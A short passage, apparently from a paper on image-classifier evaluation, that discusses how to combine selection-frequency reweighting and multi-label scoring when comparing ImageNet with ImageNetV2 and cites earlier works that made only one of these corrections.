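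Measuring the overlap would require making both corrections on the same images, by scoring each network against all valid labels and then reweighting the new images to match the old selection frequencies. The votes and labels needed for this exist for ImageNetV2 and for parts of the original validation set. Engstrom and colleagues corrected only for selection frequency, while Shankar and colleagues and Anzaku and colleagues corrected only for labels.
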